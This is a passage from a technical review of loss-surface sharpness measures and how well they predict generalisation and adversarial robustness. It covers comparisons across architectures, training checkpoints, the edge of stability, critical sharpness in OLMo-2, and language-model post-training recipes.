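The right measure can also depend on the data. The paper shows this with a linear model whose coefficients $\beta_i$ are each a product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness near a minimum is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness to $\max_i|\beta_i|$. For $\beta = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $\beta = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, the sums are 1 and 2, while the maxima are 1 and 0.5, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. The sum is the better guide if only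 a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better if many do.

These findings suggest that the correlation for the robust loss could weaken with transformers or a wider range of training settings, but they don't refute it. Stutz and colleagues also made prediction easier by mostly measuring sharpness on the test examples themselves.

*Rényi Sharpness* reports a strong and consistent correlation with generalisation on the clean loss, but for a different quantity. It divides the Hessian eigenvalues of one layer by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and defines sharpness as

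$$-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a chosen constant. The value is high when a few directions hold most of the curvature. Because only the shares matter, a layer with curvatures of 100 and 100 counts as flatter than one with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, although its loss rises far more for the same weight change. The result suggests that the spread of curvature may predict generalisation better than its size. It does not show that the worst-case rise in loss is a good predictor, and it does not cover the robust loss.

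### Does flatness protect against input attacks?

Flattening the clean loss can itself give some robustness. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, trained networks with SAM on clean images only and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Adam) | 76.0% | 3.4% |
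| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The attack was mild, with perturbations of Euclidean length at most 32/255. The usual per-pixel bound of 8/255 allows perturbations about 14 times as long on a CIFAR image.

They explain the gain by considering a layer that computes $Wx$. Changing the input by $\delta$ adds $W\delta$ to the output, and changing the weights by $V$ adds $Vx$. Later layers that tolerate one kind of change may also tolerate the other.

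They also analyse a linear classifier with one strong feature and $n$ weak features of average strength $\eta$, where a small attack can reverse only the weak features. Adversarial training multiplies the relative weight on the strong feature by $\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon)$, while SAM multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, adversarial training doubles that weight and SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. The comparison is rough because $\varepsilon$ limits changes to the inputs in adversarial training and changes to the weights in SAM. In this model, robustness comes from the features the classifier relies on, and flatness may be only a by-product.

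In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for relative flatness, a curvature measure, in a network's second-to-last layer and used it to analyse the robustness of the whole network. They conclude that flatness implies robustness only to sufficiently small input changes. For the network to stay robust to larger changes, the loss has to curve sharply away from the region where real data lie.

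Walter and colleagues also found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. This is consistent with confidence making the loss sharper on mistakes, because flatness here means low curvature, while worst-case sharpness also includes the slope. For two classes, the loss at a margin of −5 changes by 0.99 per unit of margin, almost the steepest possible, but its curvature is only 0.007. At a margin of zero, the slope is 0.5 and the curvature is 0.25. A confident mistake therefore has high worst-case sharpness despite its low curvature, so low curvature at an adversarial example is not evidence of robustness.

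*No Free Efficiency* reports that image classifiers trained more efficiently, either by starting from a pre-trained model or by using only the most valuable training examples, had a sharper clean loss than their baselines in every comparison. The study also found them less secure. Confidence complicates this result too, since training can, as the paper notes, keep increasing a network's weights and confidence after the network has fitted every training example. This could raise the measured sharpness on test examples without making the network any easier to attack.

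## Comparing different architectures

*No Free Efficiency* shows that comparing sharpness across architectures can be misleading. Liu and colleagues compared each efficiently trained network only with a baseline of the same architecture, but they measured both ResNet-18 and Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. The sharpness values are for the clean loss. Robustness is the average number of steps in a 40-step PGD attack at which the network still gives the right label.

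| Training | ResNet-18 sharpness | ResNet-18 robustness | Swin-Tiny sharpness | Swin-Tiny robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.0311 | 3.58 | 0.0010 | 3.22 |
| Pre-trained | 0.1332 | 1.00 | 0.0373 | 0.11 |
| All training images | 0.0253 | 18.60 | 0.0128 | 5.68 |
| The 20,000 most valuable images | 0.0313 | 10.03 | 0.0152 | 2.57 |

Within each architecture, pre-training and selecting images both raised sharpness and lowered robustness. The pattern reverses between architectures, where Swin-Tiny is flatter than ResNet-18 in every row but also less robust, as it is in the paper's three other training set-ups. This may partly reflect a real difference between the architectures, and may partly come from the measurement, because the same radius allows different perturbations in different networks.

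### The total budget

Liu and colleagues limit the perturbation to each parameter tensor separately. A tensor is a block of weights that the software stores together, such as one layer's weight matrix or its biases. If each of $T$ tensors moves by the full radius $\rho$, the whole perturbation has length $\rho\sqrt{T}$. That is $7.9\rho$ for a ResNet-18, which has 62 tensors, and $14.1\rho$ for a network with 200.

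The perturbation budget also depends on how the software stores the weights. An attention layer's query, key and value weights can move by $\rho$ in total if they are stored in one tensor, but by $1.7\rho$ if they are stored in three, even though the layer computes the same function.

These totals are upper limits. Liu and colleagues don't state whether they normalise each tensor's gradient separately. If they normalise the whole gradient at once, the combined length of their five steps is at most 0.001, however many tensors the network has.

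A limit per tensor also gives small tensors a large share of the budget. In a ResNet-18, batch normalisation parameters fill 40 of the 62 tensors and make up about 0.1% of the weights, but they can account for 65% of the perturbation's squared length. These parameters can have a large effect. For training on the clean loss, Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) found in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* that perturbing only the normalisation parameters in SAM could work better than perturbing all the weights, and that other equally small selections of weights did not have this effect. A comparison between networks with and without normalisation layers may therefore depend on whether the perturbation includes these parameters.

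The layerwise relative limit of Stutz and colleagues removes the dependence on the number of tensors, because the length of the whole perturbation is at most $\xi\|w\|$ however many layers there are, but perturbations of the same relative length can still have different effects.

### Depth

Take a chain of ReLU layers with one weight each, all equal to 1. For positive inputs, the output equals the input however long the chain is, so all such networks compute the same function. If every weight grows by a fraction $\xi$, a chain of $L$ layers multiplies its output by $(1+\xi)^L$:

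| Relative change $\xi$ | 18 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00075 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 0.003 | 1.06 | 1.35 |
| 0.005 | 1.09 | 1.65 |

Suppose the output is the margin of a two-class classifier and an attacked image has a margin of −5. With a perturbation radius of $\xi = 0.005$, the loss on that image rises by 0.47 in the shorter chain and by 3.2 in the longer one. The measured sharpness of the longer chain is therefore about seven times as high, although the two chains make identical predictions. The longer chain would need a radius of about 0.0009 to match the shorter chain's sharpness.

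The same trick works in larger networks. Following a ReLU layer with an extra layer that copies its inputs leaves the network's function unchanged, even on attacked inputs, but gives the adversary more weights to change. Under a layerwise limit on the perturbation, worst-case sharpness can then only stay the same or rise.

Normalisation layers prevent some of this compounding. If a layer's outputs go straight into a normalisation layer that recomputes their mean and standard deviation, multiplying the first layer's weights by 1.005 has no effect. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, recomputes these values for every input. Batch normalisation in test mode uses stored values, so the factor of 1.005 passes through to the next layer. Weight scaling can therefore affect a ResNet measured in test mode more than a transformer, which partly cancels it.

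Normalisation can't cancel a perturbation that changes the direction of a layer's output. Suppose each layer adds a relative error of 0.005 and passes on earlier errors without changing their size. The errors add up to 0.09 after 18 layers and 0.5 after 100 if they all point the same way, but only to about 0.02 and 0.05 if their directions are unrelated. A worst-case search looks for errors that add up, so its results depend more on depth than results from random perturbations do.

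Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, weaken the effect. If a block contributes a tenth of the sum, a 1% change in its output changes the sum by about 0.1%. A 100-layer residual network may therefore be much less sensitive than the 100-layer chain.

### Width

In an idealised layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, each input is 1 or −1, and the weights are independent with variance $1/n$, so the outputs have a typical size of 1. The weight matrix, input vector and output vector all have a length of about $\sqrt{n}$.

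A layerwise relative limit allows a perturbation of length $\xi\sqrt{n}$. If the perturbation is aligned with the input, it changes the output by $\xi\sqrt{n}\times\sqrt{n} = \xi n$, or $\xi\sqrt{n}$ relative to the output's length. A random perturbation of the same length changes the output by a fraction of only about $\xi$. With a radius of 0.003, the relative changes in the output are:

| Perturbation | Formula | $n = 64$ | $n = 640$ |
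|---|---|---|---|
| Relative length, worst direction | $\xi\sqrt{n}$ | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| Relative length, random direction | $\xi$ | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Each weight by a fraction $\xi$, worst signs | $0.8\,\xi\sqrt{n}$ | 0.019 | 0.061 |
| Relative spectral norm, worst direction | $2\xi$ | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Absolute length, worst direction | $\rho$ | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The worst perturbation of a given relative length has about three times as much effect in the wider layer. In this case, the effect is the same at both widths if the perturbation is limited by an absolute radius or relative to the spectral norm.

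Real networks may show less growth because their trained weights aren't independent and one perturbation has to raise the loss on many images at once. It can do so only to the extent that the layer's inputs share a direction. Inputs from a ReLU layer usually do, because they are never negative.

The effect also differs between layers. The number of inputs to the first layer depends on the image format, not the network's width, so a single $\xi$ gives later layers more influence as the network gets wider. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites a 2024 paper whose title gives a related conclusion for training, that effective SAM "requires layerwise perturbation scaling".

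### Must networks share a loss surface?

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* avoids these problems by comparing only networks on the same loss surface. The networks must have the same width and depth and be measured on the same examples. They can differ in training methods such as data augmentation, because the paper measures all of them on the same unaugmented training images. For the robust loss, every network would also have to be measured with the same input attack and $\varepsilon$.

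The rule follows from the background section's argument about shifted training and test surfaces. Two architectures have separate weight spaces, and the shift may be larger in one than in the other. Suppose one network has a curvature of 100 and a shift of 0.01, while another has a curvature of 1 and a shift of 0.2. By that section's parabola formula, the test loss exceeds the training loss by 0.005 for the first and by 0.02 for the second, so the first network has the smaller gap even though it is 100 times as sharp.

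The paper found little correlation even among transformers of the same architecture, so sharing a loss surface doesn't guarantee that sharpness will be informative. A shared surface may not be necessary either, because a PAC-Bayes bound applies to each network separately. But the bound's complexity term can differ between architectures, so sharpness alone would not be enough to compare them.

Even a small change of architecture can break the pattern. Stutz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in their ResNet-18 with smoother ones, which leaves the number of weights unchanged:

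| Activation function | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust error at the end | Robust error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | 1.21 | 6.48 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| MiSH | 1.56 | 3.54 | 59.8% | 53.7% |
| SiLU | 1.71 | 4.20 | 60.0% | 53.7% |
| GeLU | 1.55 | 4.12 | 61.1% | 56.7% |

The three networks with smoother activation functions are flatter than the baseline in the worst case but sharper on average. Their robust errors are 1.7 to 3 points lower than the baseline's at the end of training, but with early stopping one of them does worse than the baseline. Neither sharpness measure reliably reflects the effect of changing the activation function.

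### The RobustBench comparison

Stutz and colleagues compared architectures by adding pre-trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, to their plot of robust loss against average-case sharpness. Many were Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer than a standard ResNet. All of them were flatter and more robust than the paper's own ResNet-18 networks, so they continued the trend of robustness increasing with flatness.

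This is weak evidence that sharpness is comparable across architectures, because the RobustBench networks had all been stopped early, unlike the ResNet-18 networks in the plot. In the same paper, early stopping consistently lowered both sharpness and robust loss in the ResNet-18 networks, so it could have lowered both in the RobustBench networks even if architecture had no effect. The two groups may also differ in training method and training data. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't analyse the RobustBench networks in detail, because RobustBench provides only the early-stopped versions.

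A fairer test would compare the RobustBench networks with early-stopped ResNet-18 networks trained by the same methods. If sharpness were comparable across architectures, both groups should fall on the same line.

The plot also covers only average-case sharpness. In the idealised layer above, greater width increases the effect of the worst relative perturbation but not of a random one. Worst-case sharpness may therefore carry over to Wide ResNets less well than average-case sharpness. Stutz and colleagues already consider it less comparable across training methods.

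### Tests on mixed architectures

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested pooled architectures directly, but only on the clean loss. One pool contained 152 CIFAR-10 networks, built from ResNet-18 and VGG13 (a convolutional network without skip connections), each with and without batch normalisation. They varied settings such as learning rate and weight decay, and kept only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less.

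They measured the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with elementwise scaling. They also measured a finite-scale version of each, which uses actual changes in loss instead of derivatives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\!\left[\frac{L(w+\sigma |w|\odot u)-L(w)}{\sigma^2}\right], \qquad \max_{\|v\|=1}\frac{L(w+\sigma |w|\odot v)+L(w-\sigma |w|\odot v)-2L(w)}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $u$ is Gaussian noise, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $\sigma = 0.5$. The second formula is similar to worst-case sharpness, but it adds the losses at two opposite perturbations so that the slope cancels.

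Each measure's score is its contradiction ratio (CR), the fraction of network pairs in which the network with the lower value of the measure has the larger gap between test and training loss. A perfect measure has a CR of 0%, and random guessing gives about 50%. Without ties, Kendall's correlation equals $1 - 2\,\text{CR}$.

The paper gives the CR for each architecture and for the whole pool, from which one can work out the CR for pairs of different architectures:

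| Measure | Same architecture | Different architectures | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 61% | 72% | 69% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 59% | 70% | 67% |
| Finite-scale trace | 18% | 43% | 36% |
| Finite-scale largest eigenvalue | 30% | 41% | 38% |
| Function norm | 19% | 10% | 12% |

The finite-scale measures rank networks of the same architecture fairly well but do little better than guessing across architectures. The ordinary Hessian measures do worse than guessing in both cases. Cheng and colleagues fitted straight lines relating each Hessian measure to the gap, in this pool and three others that added other optimisers, datasets or architectures. Each measure accounted for at most 4% of the variation in the gap ($R^2$ of 0.01 to 0.04).

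The function norm did much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 in the first pool. It is the length of the network's logits on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's mean logit. Cheng and colleagues treat it as a measure of complexity, but it also measures confidence, since doubling every logit doubles it. All these networks have almost no training loss, so the gap between test and training loss is nearly equal to the test loss, which confident mistakes raise most. The function norm may therefore predict the gap largely because it reflects overconfidence. Repeating the test with the gap in accuracy would help to check this explanation.

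Cheng and colleagues then looked only at pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network had the larger gap. When they measured sharpness by the finite-scale trace and complexity by the function norm, this happened in 2.1% of such pairs in the first pool. When they measured complexity by the length of the weight vector instead, it happened in 29.9%.

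The 2.1% error rate is impressive, but it isn't directly comparable with a CR because it leaves out every pair where the two measures disagree. If two measures made independent errors in 12% and 36% of pairs, both would be wrong in about 7% of the pairs where they agreed. Much of the improvement could therefore come from leaving out the harder pairs. The combination also failed for Wide ResNets without batch normalisation, where it was wrong in 31.3% of the pairs it ranked.

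The benchmark by Nakai and colleagues covers three convolutional architectures. They rank networks separately within each architecture because large differences in architecture or training settings could dominate a single overall correlation. They also vary depth and width, but only for Network in Network. They found that the usefulness of different families of measures depended on the architecture, so a measure that works well within one architecture needs testing again on another.

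### Comparisons that can be defended

When comparing architectures, it is safest to compare differences measured within each one. To test whether AWP flattens the robust loss in general, one could train a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet with and without it, using several random seeds. If sharpness falls in both, the effect has the same direction in the two architectures, but its size is harder to compare. Liu and colleagues found that pre-training raised clean-loss sharpness about fourfold in ResNet-18 and 37-fold in Swin-Tiny, but the second ratio is so large mainly because the Swin-Tiny baseline was almost zero.

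Networks with different architectures should be compared at similar levels of confidence and similar robust losses at their trained weights, on both training and test examples. Saving checkpoints throughout training makes this matching easier. Researchers can then measure the whole curve of sharpness against radius, once with layerwise relative limits on the perturbation and once with spectral limits, and repeat both with radii adjusted for depth. It is reasonable to call one network flatter if its curve is lower at every radius in all four versions. If the order changes between versions, the result depends on the choice of limit or depth adjustment. Matching on loss also limits the conclusion, because it removes differences in robustness that sharpness might have predicted.

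The choice of radius is less arbitrary when the weight change has a practical source. Rounding weights to four bits to save memory, for example, applies the same rule to every network, so it makes sense to ask which architecture tolerates it better. It is best to test this directly, because sharper models do not always lose more performance. Liu and colleagues rounded three language models with 7 billion parameters and measured the drop in their average score on mathematics tests. The flattest model lost 0.1 points, but the sharpest, SimpleRL, lost 2.1 points, less than the 5.9 lost by PRIME, which was not as sharp.

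## Comparing training stages

Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, all have the same architecture, so comparing them avoids most of the problems in the previous section. But training changes the slope and level of the loss as well as its curvature, and it also changes the size of the weights and the network's confidence. All of these affect worst-case sharpness. The learning-rate schedule matters too, because the learning rate limits how much curvature the loss can have before training becomes unstable.

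### What else changes between checkpoints

The gradient on the training examples is usually large early on and small at the end. Suppose an early checkpoint has a gradient norm of 1 and a largest curvature of 50, while a late one has 0.02 and 400. In both, the gradient lies along the most curved direction. At a radius of 0.001, the loss rises as follows:

| Checkpoint | From slope | From curvature | Total rise |
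|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.001 | 0.000025 | 0.001025 |
| Late | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.00022 |

By this measurement, the network is almost five times flatter late in training than early on, although its curvature has grown eightfold. Slope accounts for nearly all of the early value, while the late value comes mostly from curvature. At a radius of 0.01, the late checkpoint is sharper, with a loss increase of 0.0202 compared with 0.0125 for the early checkpoint.

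On test examples the gradient need not shrink, so slope can still matter at the end of training.

A falling training loss alone can make a network look flatter. If training cuts a two-class network's loss on an example from 0.1 to 0.01, the slope and curvature with respect to the margin both fall about ninefold, even if weight changes move the margin as much as before. On test examples that the network gets wrong, growing confidence makes it look sharper.

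Weight size affects the comparison most when the perturbation radius is absolute. If weight decay shrinks the weights in front of a normalisation layer between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint looks sharper even if the network computes the same function. A relative radius removes this effect.

### Sharpness during robust overfitting

Stutz and colleagues tracked their baseline over 150 epochs (passes through the data), cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 60, 90 and 120. The network was most robust at epoch 60, after which robust overfitting began. Average-case sharpness, worst-case sharpness and $\lambda_{\max}$ all rose with the robust test loss, so early stopping gave a flatter point.

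*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a similar pattern in a 200-epoch run with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103. The loss, plotted every 20 epochs, was very flat before the peak and became sharper after it. The pattern also appeared with two other architectures, two other datasets and two smoother learning-rate schedules. The plots show the loss only along random directions.

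Robust overfitting can also happen with much less sharpening. In these results from Stutz and colleagues, the first value in each pair is for the early-stopped network and the second is for the end of training:

| Training method | Robust error | Robust test loss | Worst-case sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.6% to 62.8% | 1.53 to 3.91 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 54.0% to 61.2% | 1.46 to 2.12 | 2.72 |
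| Constant learning rate | 58.9% to 62.9% | 1.54 to 1.92 | 0.90 |
| AWP | 53.6% to 54.3% | 1.30 to 1.31 | 2.68 |

With label smoothing, the network ended less than half as sharp as the baseline, but its robust error rose almost as much. The network trained with AWP ended about as sharp as the label-smoothed one and hardly overfitted. A rise in sharpness is therefore a useful warning sign in a run like the baseline, but its absence doesn't show that a network has avoided robust overfitting.

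The constant-learning-rate network also fitted its training examples less closely, with a robust training loss of 0.81 compared with 0.17 for the baseline. This looser fit may explain part of its low sharpness.

### Why the largest eigenvalue works within one run

Although $\lambda_{\max}$ followed robust overfitting within the baseline's run, Stutz and colleagues found no correlation with robustness across networks:

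| Training method | $\lambda_{\max}$ (clean loss) | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervision | 389 | 57.1% |
| Adam | 540 | 57.5% |
| TRADES | 947 | 56.7% |
| AWP | 1,200 | 54.3% |
| MART | 1,285 | 61.0% |
| Baseline | 1,990 | 62.8% |
| Label smoothing | 2,484 | 61.2% |
| Batch size 8 | 3,132 | 58.2% |
| Entropy-SGD | 5,773 | 58.6% |

Entropy-SGD, a method designed to find flat minima, has the largest $\lambda_{\max}$ of the nine networks, yet its worst-case sharpness is only 1.80. The Pearson correlation between $\lambda_{\max}$ and robust error is about 0.24. The rank correlation is 0.58, so "not correlated" may be too strong, but nine networks are too few to tell.

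Both findings can hold because $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose robust overfitting quadruples it in every run. In run A it rises from 500 to 2,000, and in run B, where the weights are larger, from 100 to 400. A higher value means more overfitting within each run, but the overfitted network from B (400) still has a lower value than the early network from A (500). Neighbouring checkpoints usually have weights of similar size, so most of the change in $\lambda_{\max}$ between them reflects a real change in the loss surface. That inference is less safe for checkpoints that are far apart, because the weights may have grown or shrunk a lot.

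### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

The learning rate limits how sharp a point training can stay at. Suppose the loss in the most curved direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda q^2$, where $q$ is the distance from the minimum. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$q_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,q .$$

If $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, the distance to the minimum shrinks with every step. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 20, so a curvature of 15 halves the distance at each step and a curvature of 25 multiplies it by 1.5.

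In practice, networks tend to approach this limit and then stay near it. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) reviews the evidence for the clean loss. With a constant learning rate, $\lambda_{\max}$ often falls briefly and then rises steadily (progressive sharpening). Near $2/\eta$ it stops rising and oscillates (the edge of stability). Training would diverge there on a true quadratic, but in networks a self-stabilising effect brings the curvature back down.

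A learning-rate schedule alone can therefore change sharpness. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the limit on curvature tenfold, so the curvature can start to rise again. The limit also depends on the optimiser. For Adam with its usual momentum of 0.9, it is 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent, and it applies to a Hessian rescaled by Adam's separate step size for each weight.

The baseline of Stutz and colleagues probably shows this effect. Its learning rate fell from 0.05 to 0.00005, which raised the limit $2/\eta$ from 40 to 40,000. The final $\lambda_{\max}$ was 1,990, about 50 times the initial limit. The comparison is rough, because momentum and small batches shift the limit and the eigenvalue is for the clean loss. Even so, the weights could hardly have stayed at such a sharp point before the first cut in the learning rate.

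Their experiments with different starting learning rates also fit this account, at least at the low end:

| Starting learning rate | Worst-case sharpness | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.02 | 63.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.49 | 62.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 61.9% |
| 0.2 | 5.75 | 59.7% |

The lowest rate gave by far the sharpest network. The other three differ by little more than retraining alone can cause.

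### Does the adversarial loss behave the same way?

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) tracked sharpness during adversarial training and found two stages. At first, the adversarial loss fell almost without interruption while its sharpness rose. Then both oscillated while trending downward overall. The two stages appeared in a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer.

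The downward trend matters for comparing checkpoints because, even at a constant learning rate, a later checkpoint can be sharper or flatter than an earlier one, depending on the training stage of each. The trend may also help explain why the network that Stutz and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate ended so flat.

Robust overfitting often coincides with a sudden cut in the learning rate, but it also occurs without one. Rice and colleagues found that networks trained with smoother schedules had smoother learning curves but still overfitted, and their best robust test error was worse than with sudden cuts.

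*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) gives the cut a role in both the improvement and the later decline. The paper treats the weights as a cloud of points that the randomness of training spreads around a centre. To second order, this spread adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i s_i^2$$

to the average loss at a minimum, where $s_i^2$ is the variance of the cloud along the direction with curvature $\lambda_i$. Cutting the learning rate shrinks the cloud, especially in sharp directions, and robustness jumps. The Hessian eigenvalues then keep rising until they outweigh the smaller spread, and test robustness gradually declines. With a curvature of 100 and a variance of 0.01, for example, one direction adds 0.5. A tenfold drop in variance reduces this to 0.05, and a tenfold rise in curvature brings it back to 0.5.

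By this account, checkpoints from before and after a cut can have the same curvature but very different robustness, because the spread has changed. Worst-case sharpness at a fixed radius would not show that difference.

Comparing checkpoints at the same point of a repeating learning rate schedule can separate the effect of longer training from that of the learning rate. Stutz and colleagues tried a learning rate that cycles between 0.2 and 0 every 30 epochs. Robust error was 53.6% after two cycles and 56.9% after four. Between those points, average-case sharpness rose from 0.35 to 0.62, but worst-case sharpness fell from 1.50 to 0.80. A fall of that size could be due to chance. The result gives some evidence that longer training raises average-case sharpness at an equal learning rate, but no evidence that it raises worst-case sharpness.

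### Critical sharpness

Computing $\lambda_{\max}$ for a large language model can take hundreds of iterations, and some of the fast software these models rely on doesn't support second derivatives. Kalra and colleagues say that most studies have therefore used networks of around 10 million parameters, and they propose a measure that needs less computation, based on the learning rate at which training becomes unstable.

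Let $\Delta$ be the direction of the optimiser's next update. The critical learning rate $\eta_c$ is the smallest one at which a step along $\Delta$ would increase the loss, and critical sharpness is

$$\lambda_c = \frac{2}{\eta_c}, \qquad \eta_c = \inf\{\eta > 0 : L(w-\eta\Delta) > L(w)\}.$$

The search for $\eta_c$ has three steps:

1. Start from a guess. Double it until the step increases the loss, or halve it until the step no longer does. The answer then lies between the last two values.
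2. Test the midpoint of this interval and keep the half that contains the answer. Repeat until the two ends differ by less than a sixteenth.
3. Take the midpoint as $\eta_c$.

Each test needs one forward pass, which runs the examples through the network and computes the loss. Each measurement after the first uses the previous answer as its guess and needs only five or six passes.

If the loss is quadratic along the update, critical sharpness equals

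$$\lambda_{\text{dir}} = \frac{\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\Delta^\top g}.$$

Kalra and colleagues call this directional sharpness, but it is unrelated to the score of that name by Tan and colleagues. For plain gradient descent, it is an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, weighted by how strongly the gradient points along each eigenvector. It is at most $\lambda_{\max}$, which it reaches when the gradient lies along the most curved direction.

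Critical sharpness can therefore change even when the curvature doesn't. For example, the loss $50a^2 + 0.5b^2$ from the search section has $\lambda_{\max} = 100$ everywhere. At $(0, 1)$ the gradient points along $b$, and critical sharpness is 1. At $(0.01, 1)$ the gradient has equal components along $a$ and $b$, and critical sharpness is 50.5. A rise in critical sharpness between two checkpoints may mean that the loss has become more curved, or only that the update now points in a more curved direction.

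Kalra and colleagues saw such a difference in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. When every step used the whole dataset, $\lambda_{\max}$ rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the edge of stability. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start. In a language model of about 100 million parameters, critical sharpness closely followed the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian. Both fell while the learning rate warmed up, levelled off while it was constant, and rose as it decayed.

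They then measured critical sharpness at public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers pre-trained it on 4 trillion tokens of web text, then mid-trained it on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mixture. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of pre-training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and through mid-training. This rise is the first evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale.

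The learning rate fell throughout the period in which sharpness rose, so the result can't separate the effect of longer training from that of the schedule. Three details of the measurement also matter:

- The batches were about 60 times smaller than in the original training, which changes the stability limit.
- The original optimiser state was not available, so Kalra and colleagues rebuilt it over 100 steps with the weights held fixed.
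- They used web text for the pre-training checkpoints and the selective mixture for the mid-training ones. The trend within each stage is therefore more reliable than any difference in level between the stages.

Critical sharpness follows only the direction of the next update, which normally lowers the loss at first, so it is not a worst-case measure. All these results are also for the ordinary loss. A version for the robust loss would have to replace the forward pass at each trial step with a new, full attack on the inputs.

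The same idea can show how training on one task affects another. Relative critical sharpness is based on the step size at which an update computed for one loss starts to raise a second loss. Kalra and colleagues computed updates to the pre-trained OLMo-2 model for mixtures of web text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times as high for the web-text loss as for the other tasks. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, which suggested that this mixture would be a good compromise. In training runs, about 60% web text gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

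### Longer pre-training and sensitivity to weight changes

Fine-tuning may damage sharper checkpoints more. Springer et al. (2025) argued that language models become more sensitive to weight changes as pre-training continues. This could explain catastrophic overtraining, in which extra pre-training makes a model worse after fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the sensitivity to sharpness, which rises as the learning rate decays during pre-training. The paper also mentions another possible explanation, that a model of fixed size has to give up more of what it has learned when it already fits the pre-training data closely.

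*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the sharpness account with experiments. It compares 60-million-parameter language models trained with SAM and with AdamW on 12 to 192 billion tokens. After training, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the weights or rounded them to four bits. Rounding increased the loss much more after long training, but SAM reduced this increase, by a factor of two to three in the best cases. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods also made the models less sensitive, so the schedule matters as well as the amount of training. These tests measure sensitivity to noise and rounding, not to the worst-case weight change.

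A trend in sharpness across language-model checkpoints may not hold for image models, so it is weak evidence about adversarially trained image classifiers. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studied how much a small weight change during fine-tuning alters the final network. Longer pre-training made small image models more stable but could make language models less stable.

### Comparing post-training recipes

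Developers usually turn a pre-trained language model into a useful assistant by further training, known as post-training. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu and colleagues compared post-training recipes using the three language models from the rounding test in the previous section. One, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, is instruction-tuned, which normally means that it first learned from example answers. By their account, the other two skipped that stage and learned by reinforcement learning alone, from rewards for their own answers. The clean-loss sharpness on two sets of mathematics problems was:

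| Model | GSM8K | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.0615 | 0.0398 |
| SimpleRL | 0.9120 | 0.5183 |
| PRIME | 0.5565 | 0.5032 |

At this radius and on these texts, the reinforcement-learning models are 9 to 15 times as sharp as the instruction-tuned one. This large gap appears on both problem sets, and the models have similar architectures, so differences in depth or width are unlikely to explain it.

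It is much less clear that reinforcement learning made the other models sharper, because Liu and colleagues report no value for the base model, the common starting point for post-training. If the base model's sharpness were about 0.9, instruction tuning would have flattened the loss and reinforcement learning would have changed little. If it were about 0.06, reinforcement learning would have made the loss sharper.

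The models may not share the same base model. Liu and colleagues state that both reinforcement-learning models came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, but the full name of one is Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, which suggests that it came from the general Qwen2.5 model instead of Qwen2.5-Math.

Differences in gradient size could also explain part of the gap. A model trained on written solutions may have a low loss and a small gradient on similar text. Training only on rewards for the model's own answers does less to fit it to that text, so its gradient there may be larger. Liu and colleagues report neither the starting losses nor the gradient norms.

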